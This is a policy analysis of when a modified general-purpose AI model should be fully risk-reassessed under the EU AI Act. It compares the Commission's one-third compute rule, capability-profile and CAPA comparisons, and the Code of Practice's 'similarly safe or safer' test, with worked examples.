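# When a modified AI model should be fully reassessed: comparing the triggers

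## What a full reassessment is and why modified models need a trigger

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently. Developers of the most capable models assess the risks before release. They test, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and they decide whether the safeguards are adequate. But models keep changing after release. Suppose a company takes a model that passed its assessment, trains it further on a few thousand examples from its own business, and connects it to a web browser to look things up and fill in forms. Does anyone have to assess it again?

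That depends on the trigger, the condition that makes a full reassessment due. Regulators and developers have several candidates: modification that uses a set fraction of the original training's computing, a measured jump in what the model can do, a list of kinds of change, a judgement about the effect on safety, or a review by calendar or by company. These can give different answers for the company with the browser, and the differences are easier to understand after seeing what people do to models after release and what a full reassessment costs.

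The question has legal weight in the European Union, where the AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its class for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. When the Code came out in July 2025, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic among its supporters; Meta had announced that it would not sign. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according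 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The ways a model changes

In this report, a modification is any change to a model, or to the way someone runs it, made after the last assessment. Many modifications change the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists the main methods. Full fine-tuning continues the training and adjusts every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small add-on matrices in selected layers. For example, a layer whose weights form a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 holds 25 million numbers. LoRA might learn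 a correction to that grid as the product of two matrices, 5,000 by 10 and 10 by 5,000, which together hold 100,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Developers can use either method for quite different kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and is trained toward the better ones by a reward, often based on human judgements. Distillation trains a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model. Developers call all training after the first large run "post-training".

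Some changes to the weights need little or no training. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Quantisation stores each weight at lower numerical precision, so the model takes less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes parts of the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect quantisation and pruning mostly to make a model worse at its tasks.

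Other modifications don't change the weights. A developer can give the model tools, such as a browser or the ability to run code. The developer can also write software around the model ("scaffolding") that splits a job into steps and passes them among several copies. Or the developer can allow more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering or acting, so that the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best.

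Whether these count as changes to the model depends on terminology, which differs between papers. Pacchiardi and colleagues class tools, scaffolding and repeated sampling as system-level techniques that may improve the underlying model's performance but do not directly modify it. Samwald and colleagues treat the same model with different tools as different versions of it. They list further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute together as things that can change a model's capabilities (what it can do when someone makes it try), propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (what its surroundings let it do). Under Pacchiardi and colleagues' terminology, the company that added a browser has not modified the model, so a rule that covers only "the model" could miss the browser.

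There is also no natural point at which an altered model becomes a different one. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose owners replace every plank, and conclude that no objective line exists. Some models could also keep learning from their users after deployment, leaving no single update to trigger a review. Where to draw the line is therefore a policy decision.

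### Four steps and at least four weeks

A full reassessment repeats the whole risk assessment of a model, which has four steps under the Code. The provider first identifies the risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It adds any other systemic risks it finds and writes scenarios for how each risk could come about. It then analyses each risk by searching the literature and incident records, testing the model, working out the path from model to harm, and estimating how probable and severe the harm would be. Next it compares the results, with a safety margin, against acceptance criteria it wrote down beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts again from identification.

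Testing is probably the hardest part to hurry. Testers must elicit the model's full capabilities, using at least the skill of a realistic attacker and the tools the model will have in use. They may need the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest that a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field indicates that a tester is qualified. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one the provider can already use as a safe reference, or the provider searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code's drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

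A provider that released one update a month, and spent twenty business days fully assessing each, would keep its evaluators at work for 240 of the roughly 250 working days in a year. Each assessment would finish at about the time the next update replaced the model it covered. Even a single release can involve several versions of a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside assessors of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking received early checkpoints, which are snapshots taken during development, as well as the final launch candidates.

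The Code reduces the work of reassessment in two ways. Providers may reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. Between full assessments, they run lighter checks, such as automated tests, at points they choose and justify in advance. These points could be after a certain time, after a certain amount of training compute, or when they open the model to more users. A worrying result can then trigger a full reassessment.

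The full process is due before a model first goes on the market, and again when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish the reassessment before putting that change on the market. CSET says the process is due before a "significant update", so a trigger is needed to determine which updates are significant.

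### Missed dangers and needless reviews

A trigger can fail to fire when a modification has made the model materially more dangerous, and the public then gets a model whose safety case describes a different one. It can also fire when a modification has changed nothing important. Pacchiardi and colleagues give examples of alterations that cannot substantially change behaviour, such as a new file format or different chips that yield the same outputs. Fully reassessing a model after one of these would take weeks of specialists' time and reveal nothing new.

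Needless reviews can also reduce safety, because many updates repair faults, and a developer who has to wait a month for each repair has a reason to save repairs up. Making a given trigger more sensitive means it misses fewer dangerous changes but causes more needless reviews, so a trigger should be judged on both.

A rule to reassess a model whenever its risk has risen is not enough by itself, because finding out whether the risk has risen is the purpose of the reassessment. Rules therefore use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the change in risk. Even a rule that relies on expert judgement needs some evidence that takes fewer resources to gather than a full reassessment.

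Triggers that rely on proxies can miss dangerous changes in two ways. A trigger is *blind* when it does not fire even though a modification has materially raised the risk. For example, a trigger that counts only training compute misses the danger added by connecting a model to a browser, which takes no training but lets the model act on live websites. A trigger is *gameable* when someone can keep it from firing without making the modification any less risky. If a rule requires reassessment whenever a single fine-tuning run exceeds a set size, a developer can split the run in two and end up with much the same model without a reassessment. Blindness can occur without bad intent, and better measurement might fix it, whereas gameability depends on who defines the measure and does the counting.

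GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard release to outside users. Trusted access programmes, which open a model to selected users on special terms, have received less consistent attention, although they may materially change the risk even when the model's weights stay the same.

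### Retesting and responsibility

Rules on modified models often conflate what someone must retest with who is legally responsible for the modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) deal mainly with legal responsibility. The original provider is the organisation that developed the model and put it on the market. If that organisation develops the model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model, even if the provider has distilled, quantised or merged it. The organisation remains the provider and keeps its duty to assess systemic risk continuously.

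A downstream modifier is a different organisation that changes the model without acting for the original provider. It becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator for this is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses less than that, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A modifier that exceeds this threshold when changing a model with systemic risk takes on the duties for such models, including risk assessment.

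Whether the company with the browser must fully reassess the model therefore depends on whether it is the original provider, even if the weights and the browser are identical. Suppose it is the original provider of a model with systemic risk and has signed the Code. The Code lists further training and new tools as examples of grounds for a full reassessment, so if they materially change what the model can do or reach, the company must finish the reassessment before customers get the new version. If it is instead an outside firm, it has no provider's duties for the model by the Commission's indicator, because training on a few thousand examples uses far less than a third of the original compute and the browser doesn't count toward that threshold.

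The outside firm's version is still partly covered. The European Commission reasons that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change systemic risk, which suggests that it expects the provider to have allowed for smaller ones. The Code also requires safeguards robust enough to withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. The high threshold may be a sensible way to divide legal work, and the Commission defends it as a way to spare the many developers who build on existing models. But it was chosen to decide who should carry a provider's obligations, so it is weak evidence that a change below it needs no testing.

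Sometimes it is unclear who made the modification. For example, a customer may fine-tune a model through the original provider's online interface, choosing the data while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment and says control over the weights may be an important factor.

Medical device regulators faced the same problem much earlier. In the United States, a maker can bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. If the maker later changes the material, battery or software, it must decide whether the change requires a new application.

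The AI Act uses a related concept, "substantial modification", for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues find that this definition does not carry over directly to general-purpose models, which have no intended purpose in that sense. The part about planning is more promising, because a provider might work out in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could shift a model's behaviour and prepare for changes within that limit. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will arrive soon.

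## The case for a compute trigger: the EU one-third rule

Developers can measure how much compute fine-tuning uses even when they cannot predict how it will change a model, and the EU's rule for modified models relies on that measurement. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The rule does not cover the original provider's own updates.

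### What the rule requires

The AI Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider, so the European Commission supplied the test of "significant change". It drew on general EU product guidance, under which an important change to a product's original performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. The one-third figure is an "indicative criterion", so crossing it is evidence of a significant change. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so firms have good reason to follow them.

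If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, it uses a fallback threshold based on that model's class. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. It normally counts a model trained with more than that as general-purpose if the model can generate language, images or video.

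A modifier's duties after crossing the threshold also depend on the original model's class. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties are limited to the modification, so the modifier only has to cover the data it added, and it does not have to assess systemic risk. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

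If the original is a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft from April 2025, specified that the modifier should carry out a new risk assessment, using whatever information it can get about the original. The modifier can contest the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced models, but not by pointing to safeguards.

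So the one-third rule leads to a full reassessment only when someone modifies a model with systemic risk.

### Why the Commission counts compute

The European Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but defends using it on mostly practical grounds. A model's capabilities depend on both its size and the amount of its training data. Compute combines the two in one number, so a regulator can set a single threshold instead of one for each.

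Developers can also tell in advance whether a large training run will cross a compute threshold, because they plan the run and reserve the hardware before it starts. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. With a compute trigger, a modifier can therefore budget for a reassessment or choose a smaller modification before starting work.

Estimating compute takes no special expertise. One method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose a firm rents 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week. The Commission's example for this chip uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. With those figures, the week's total is about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. The firm could work this out from its cloud bill without employing anyone who can evaluate a model for biological or cyber risk.

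Providers only have to estimate compute to within 30%, in their best judgement. Because the rule compares two estimates, errors in opposite directions could make a true ratio of one third come out as 18%. Few modifiers are close enough to the threshold for this to matter.

A trigger that is easy to check is valuable because many firms have to check whether they meet it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP or more. Many firms may modify each one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a very small firm could in principle be fined €15 million for misjudging its status. Such a firm would understandably prefer a numerical threshold to a standard like "significant change".

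The Commission also considered defining general-purpose models by their capabilities, but judged that these models have too many uses for anyone to list the defining capabilities precisely. In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office said that benchmarks were too immature to provide reliable criteria and that training compute was the best available metric for legal certainty. Both judgements concerned which models count as general-purpose, but they apply at least as strongly to modifications, where the test would have to detect a difference between two models. The Commission has left open the option of using benchmarks later.

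The Commission also justifies the rule by the effects it expects from a modification of this size, though it cites no experiments. It expects the model to change noticeably, in ways that matter to regulators and to firms building on it. It also expects so much training to require a lot of new data, which is why the copyright duties apply, and to alter systemic risk in ways the original provider could not foresee.

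### Five trillion tokens

The second way to estimate compute shows what the rule means in practice. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in training, a standard model performs about six operations per parameter (the parameters are mostly the model's weights). Two of these come from the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. With P parameters and D tokens, this gives

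compute ≈ 6 × P × D.

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the 6 and the P cancel when the modification's compute is divided by the original's, leaving only the ratio of tokens. A modifier doing ordinary fine-tuning therefore crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. A business that fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, or several thousand long documents, uses 1/500,000 of that compute. The firm with 64 rented chips would have to run them for more than two years to reach the one-third threshold.

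The same arithmetic explains why the European Commission set the line relative to the original model. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens took a tenth of the compute, so its line in FLOP is ten times lower. Each token of fine-tuning also takes a tenth of the compute, so the modifier again reaches the line at 5 trillion tokens. If the line were a fixed number of FLOP, modifiers of the smaller model could train on ten times as much data before crossing it. The Commission wants to treat models equally whatever their number of parameters, and to avoid discouraging firms from modifying small ones.

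This equality holds for parameters but not for the length of the original training. The examples in the Commission's annex include a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, and one with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion. Although the two are almost the same size, a modifier reaches the threshold at 6 trillion tokens for the first and 12 trillion for the second. The longer the original developer trained, the more a modifier can add without becoming a provider, and the Commission does not explain why this should be so.

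The fallback produces a larger oddity, because the same modification can create obligations for one modifier but not another. Suppose a model with systemic risk took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A modifier that knows this figure has a threshold of about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. One that neither knows nor can estimate it has a threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 50 times lower. If both make the same modification using 10^25 FLOP, the first has used 2% of the original compute and has no obligations under the rule. The second has used about three times its threshold and must assess the model's systemic risks.

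| Original model | Original training compute (FLOP) | Line if the modifier knows this figure | Fallback line | How many times lower the fallback is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 6 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 63 |
| Large model with systemic risk | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 50 |

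The discrepancy arises because the fallback assumes that the original model used the least compute that would normally put it in its class. This is cautious, but the size of the discrepancy depends on how much compute the original actually used. For an original just below 10^25 FLOP, the fallback is about 100 times lower than one third of its actual compute, while for one just above 10^25 the two are almost equal. As developers train larger models, the gap for the largest ones will widen unless the EU raises the 10^25 threshold.

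A low fallback gives modifiers a reason to find out the real compute figure, but they may struggle to do so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes computational resources in the documentation that original providers prepare for the authorities, but not in the list of what they give to downstream firms. Modifiers of open-weight models can count the parameters themselves and often find the number of training tokens in the developer's published description, but for a closed model they may have neither figure.

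Even the fallback threshold is far above the compute used in everyday fine-tuning. For the model with 70 billion parameters, it corresponds to about 79 billion tokens, nearly 8,000 times the 10 million the business used.

### Earlier versions used fixed lines

Before the EU settled on a fraction, California legislators had proposed a fixed number. Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is nearly a third of the training compute for an original just over 10^26 operations, much like the EU rule, but 6% for an original of 5 × 10^26. The Californian threshold would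 therefore have become stricter, relative to the original, as models grew.

The AI Office also began with fixed thresholds. Its April 2025 draft set them at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^22 FLOP for the rest, because 10^22 was then its proposed threshold for general-purpose models. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the draft threshold is equivalent to about 8 billion tokens. The final rule raised this to 5 trillion, more than 600 times higher. The change to a relative threshold therefore also relaxed the rule considerably for many models, although the Commission explains it as a matter of equal treatment.

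The Commission left a useful test from the draft out of the final section on modifiers. Under that test, a modifier that knew the original model's training compute would also have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the original training and the modification together passed 10^25 FLOP. Suppose an original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an outside firm adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the level at which the law presumes systemic risk, but the firm has added only 22% and so isn't a provider by the one-third indicator. The AI Office had given a good reason for covering this case, which was that nobody would have assessed the original's systemic risk because it was below the threshold.

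### A rule that almost nobody meets

The European Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but it calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute. In the draft guidelines, the AI Office went further and assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The final guidelines do not include that assumption.

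Post-training on this scale exists. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite an estimate that post-training may have accounted for 40% of the total compute for o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. That would be two thirds as much compute as all the earlier training. The one-third rule would not have applied to OpenAI, which was modifying its own model, but an outside firm that did the same would be well over the threshold.

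Still, growth in modifiers' compute is not enough to make the Commission's prediction come true. The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute, so modifiers' compute has to grow faster than that of the developers whose models they modify. If both grow tenfold, the same few modifiers will cross the threshold. The prediction seems most plausible for older open-weight models, because their original compute is fixed while the price of computing falls.

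For now, the rule works as a backstop for the rare outside firm that does something close to training a new model. A full reassessment is hard to object to in that case. The dispute is over modifications below the one-third compute threshold.

### A legal critique and the best reply

In their article, the legal scholar Hacker and the operations management professor Holweg argue that the test should be whether a modification substantially increases at least one relevant risk, such as discrimination, harmful content or help with weapons. They reject the assumption that a small fine-tune is a minor modification, since a little training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They also point out that some modifications have no meaningful compute figure. Examples are retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question,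 and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation.

They illustrate the gap with a firm that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on a forum full of hate speech. The original provider did not do the fine-tuning, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't cover an ordinary chatbot. If the firm doesn't count as a provider, nobody has to evaluate the result.

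Hacker and Holweg considered treating every fine-tune as substantial unless thorough tests show that the risks are materially unchanged. They think this fits the logic of the Act but would overburden firms that lack the staff to run the tests. So they propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a second route to provider status, which they call "consequence scanning". It comes from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice. If the scan shows that the modification creates a major risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used. If the added risk is systemic, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

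Under this test, a system that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive would normally pass, as would fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data. A system that retrieves documents from a nuclear oversight agency would not pass, nor would training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, even though that training may take very little compute.

The first defence of the Commission's rule is that it already has this flexibility. Hacker and Holweg were responding to the April 2025 draft, in which crossing the compute threshold created a presumption. In the final text, the test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the compute figure is only an indicator. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, likewise describes significant change as the core test and one third as a rule of thumb. On this reading, the Commission could already treat the firm with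 the hate-speech chatbot as a provider.

This reply is weaker than it looks. In the *General FAQ*, the European Commission tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm would reasonably conclude that it won't become a provider if it uses less. The guidelines don't correct that impression. In them, the Commission says that a model below the compute threshold for general-purpose models can still qualify as one, but it gives modifiers no similar warning and no example of a small modification that would make them providers.

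A better reply is that companies would find it hard to predict the outcome of a scan-based test. Hacker and Holweg discuss a retrieval system for industrial maintenance that consults outdated manuals, which could lead to a worker being injured or killed. A scan would reveal that danger. Yet they conclude that the firm should not count as a model provider, because liability law already gives it a reason to choose the right manuals, and only truly catastrophic consequences of a retrieval system should count. That may be right, but a small company could not be expected to work it out unaided. The burden also grows in harder cases, such as reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. There they would typically want further test results on top of the scan, and would treat a modifier without them as a provider. This brings back much of the testing that the scan was supposed to avoid.

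The modifier would also be scanning its own product, and a finding of major risk would bring it new legal duties. Hacker and Holweg themselves expect firms to arrange their affairs to avoid provider status, and think they should. An inspector can check a compute estimate against hardware records, but it is much harder to show that a firm should have foreseen a danger it left off its list.

These points support keeping a compute line, and Hacker and Holweg also support keeping one. They consider every available proxy crude but value the clarity of compute. However, they think a line as high as one third is justifiable only if a scan always accompanies it. The case for compute is strongest when it sets a threshold above which reassessment is automatic and nobody has to argue about risk. The Commission's reasons show that compute is easy to count, which supports using it as the first test but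 not the only one.

### Since enforcement began

The European Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. There is little sign that it has done so. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, gives two different 2026 publication dates for the guidelines. Both are probably mistakes, because they conflict and the update describes the same 10^23 threshold as the 2025 text.

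The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The rules for imposing those fines were still in draft in October. Under the draft, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A modifier that wrongly believed it was under the one-third threshold could therefore be fined long after releasing its model.

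It is unclear whether the AI Office has yet treated any modifier as a provider because of the one-third rule. Because so few modifications come near the threshold, the first dispute may well concern one far below it. The Commission would then have to argue that the change was significant without support from its own indicator.

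## The case for measuring the change in capability

Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and some critics of the one-third rule would rather measure capability directly. They argue that the risk of a model helping someone break into a network depends on how good the model is at breaking into networks. An afternoon of training raises that risk if it makes the model much better at this, while a modification that uses a lot of compute without improving the skill probably leaves the risk about the same. These critics would therefore judge whether a modification matters by testing the model before and after it and comparing the results.

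Microsoft made this case in a June 2025 paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, while the Commission was still working on its guidelines. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Microsoft calls capability evaluations the best metric. Like the AI Office, it accepts compute for now because benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) can't yet give firms legal certainty. Models reach the top score, new benchmarks replace old ones, and there is no standard way to run them. But Microsoft warns that a compute threshold covers too many models and misses large gains that take little compute.

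Microsoft's best example concerns the April 2025 draft's test, which added the modifier's compute to the original model's. Under that test, a small firm that made a minor safety fix to a model just under 10^25 FLOP could become responsible for the whole model's systemic risks, so it might skip the fix. A capability test wouldn't discourage the fix, because a fix of this kind shouldn't make the model score higher on any dangerous capability.

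Microsoft asked the EU to allow capability tests as an optional alternative to the compute threshold, so that a modifier above the threshold could avoid the duties by showing that its model is no better than the original. It did not ask the EU to cover modifiers who stay below the threshold but make a model much more capable, although its argument applies equally to them.

It also proposed a lenient comparison, in which the modified model would pass if it scored no higher than the original in most of the relevant benchmark categories. It suggested six categories: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long documents, autonomous planning and tool use, and software engineering. A model could become far better at software engineering and at acting autonomously, probably the two abilities most useful to a hacker, and still pass because it scored no higher in the other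 four categories.

### Comparing capability profiles

Pacchiardi and colleagues worked out in more detail how a regulator might compare two models. They asked when a modified model counts as a new one under the AI Act. That question differs slightly from when a reassessment is due, but a regulator could use the same measurements for both.

Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, which is a list of scores in four broad cognitive domains. Testers rate the difficulty of each task in advance and then see how often the model succeeds at each level of difficulty. To compare the profiles, they take the change in each domain, ignoring whether it is a gain or a loss, and combine the four changes into one number. There are two obvious ways to do this. If O₁ to O₄ are the original model's scores and A₁ to A₄ are the altered model's, then

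L1 distance = |A₁ − O₁| + |A₂ − O₂| + |A₃ − O₃| + |A₄ − O₄|

L∞ distance = the largest of those four changes.

The choice matters when an improvement is concentrated in one domain. Consider two modifications, on a scale made up for the example:

| Modification | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Narrow | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

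The two models have changed equally by L1, but the narrow one has changed three times as much by L∞. An L∞ threshold of 0.5 would therefore trigger a full reassessment of the narrow one but not the broad one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1, partly because it takes every domain into account and partly because it adds up changes over time. Suppose one update raises the first domain by 0.2 and a later update raises the second by 0.2. The L1 distance from the original model is 0.2 after the first update and 0.4 after both. The L∞ distance is 0.2 each time, so a regulator relying on it could miss improvements in one domain after another. Changes within a domain add up only if they are in the same direction. A gain of 0.2 followed by a loss of 0.2 in the same domain returns the L1 distance to zero.

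L∞ is underrated as a trigger for reassessment, because a model that has become an expert hacker is dangerous even if it is no better at anything else. A regulator could use both measures and reassess a model when either crosses its threshold. It would also want to separate gains from losses. Both distances count a 0.6 loss in one domain after compression the same as a 0.6 gain, but a loss of ability is much less likely to justify a month of tests.

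A more serious problem is that the four domains are broad. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that profiles suit a regulator who wants a model to count as new when its behaviour changes across a large set of tasks, but not when it only gets better at a few specific ones. A fine-tune on laboratory protocols for growing viruses might improve the model at only a few tasks and barely change any of the four scores. Neither distance would then be large enough to trigger a reassessment.

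### Comparing answers one by one

The other method that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe looks at individual answers. Both models take the same multiple-choice test, and testers measure how often they agree, using a formula called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement) that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

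Testers calculate the observed agreement by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over all the questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The arithmetic is easier in the simple version, which counts only the answer each model picks. Take 100 questions with four options each. The original model gets 80 right, the modified model also gets 80 right, and they pick the same answer on 85. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. They would both be wrong 4% of the time, and a third of those times they would land on the same wrong answer, which adds 1.3%. The expected agreement is therefore 0.653, and

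CAPA = (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.57.

So the modified model answers quite differently from the original, even though it is no more accurate.

Now suppose that the original gets only the 50 easiest questions right. The modified model gives the same answers except on the next 10 in difficulty, which it gets right. Observed agreement is 0.90, expected agreement is about 0.37, and CAPA is 0.84. By CAPA, this modified model is much closer to its original than the first was, but it is the one that has learned to answer harder questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues make the general point that neither measure reliably rises with the other. This is a strong reason not to use CAPA alone as a safety trigger.

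In the full version of CAPA, which uses probabilities, an unmodified model compared with itself scores 1 only if it is always certain of its answer. Suppose a test has two options per question and a model always gives the right one a probability of 90%. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the expected agreement is also 0.82, so CAPA is zero. Real models are more confident on some questions than on others, so they would score above zero. Still, a regulator would need to know how the original model scores against itself before drawing conclusions from a low score.

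Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. A regulator comparing answers with CAPA would need a huge collection of benchmarks to capture that breadth, and the result would depend heavily on which benchmarks it chose. Profiles also predict performance on unfamiliar kinds of task. The same team has proposed using them to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so one set of tests could serve both purposes. But for a safety trigger, CAPA's sensitivity to the choice of questions could be useful, because a regulator worried about chemical weapons could choose questions about chemistry.

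They set no threshold for either measure. Some threshold is necessary, because a model with any randomness in it will show slight differences even when compared with itself. However, they regard the level as a policy choice, and say that choosing well may take data they don't have on how many altered models each candidate threshold would catch. That is reasonable for scientists advising a regulator, but the compute trigger is attractive because it gives firms a number they can look up, and the capability trigger still lacks one.

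### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The Code of Practice already contains a comparison of this kind in Appendix 2, which lets a provider show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Samwald and colleagues apply the test to each systemic risk separately, so a model could pass for biological weapons and fail for cyberattacks.

The provider first needs a safe reference model. Normally this is a model whose risk was found acceptable in a full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The provider must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. The Code assumes that providers know enough about their own models. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also be the reference, even if it was never fully assessed. This is convenient for companies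 with older models, but the comparison may then start from a model whose risk nobody has assessed to the Code's standard.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- After identifying the risks afresh, the provider foresees no materially different scenario for how the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all the relevant lightweight benchmarks. The provider may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
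- The provider knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds for thinking it has risen.

The condition about scores is stricter than the one Microsoft wanted, since it covers all the relevant benchmarks instead of a majority of categories. It also counts only gains, which suits a safety test better than a measure of distance does. But light benchmarks are imprecise. If a model solves 40% of a 200-question benchmark, chance alone gives that score a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Reducing the error to half a point would take nearly 10,000 questions. A provider with a small benchmark therefore can't tell a negligible gain from a modest one, and under the Code it should allow for such uncertainty with a sufficiently wide safety margin.

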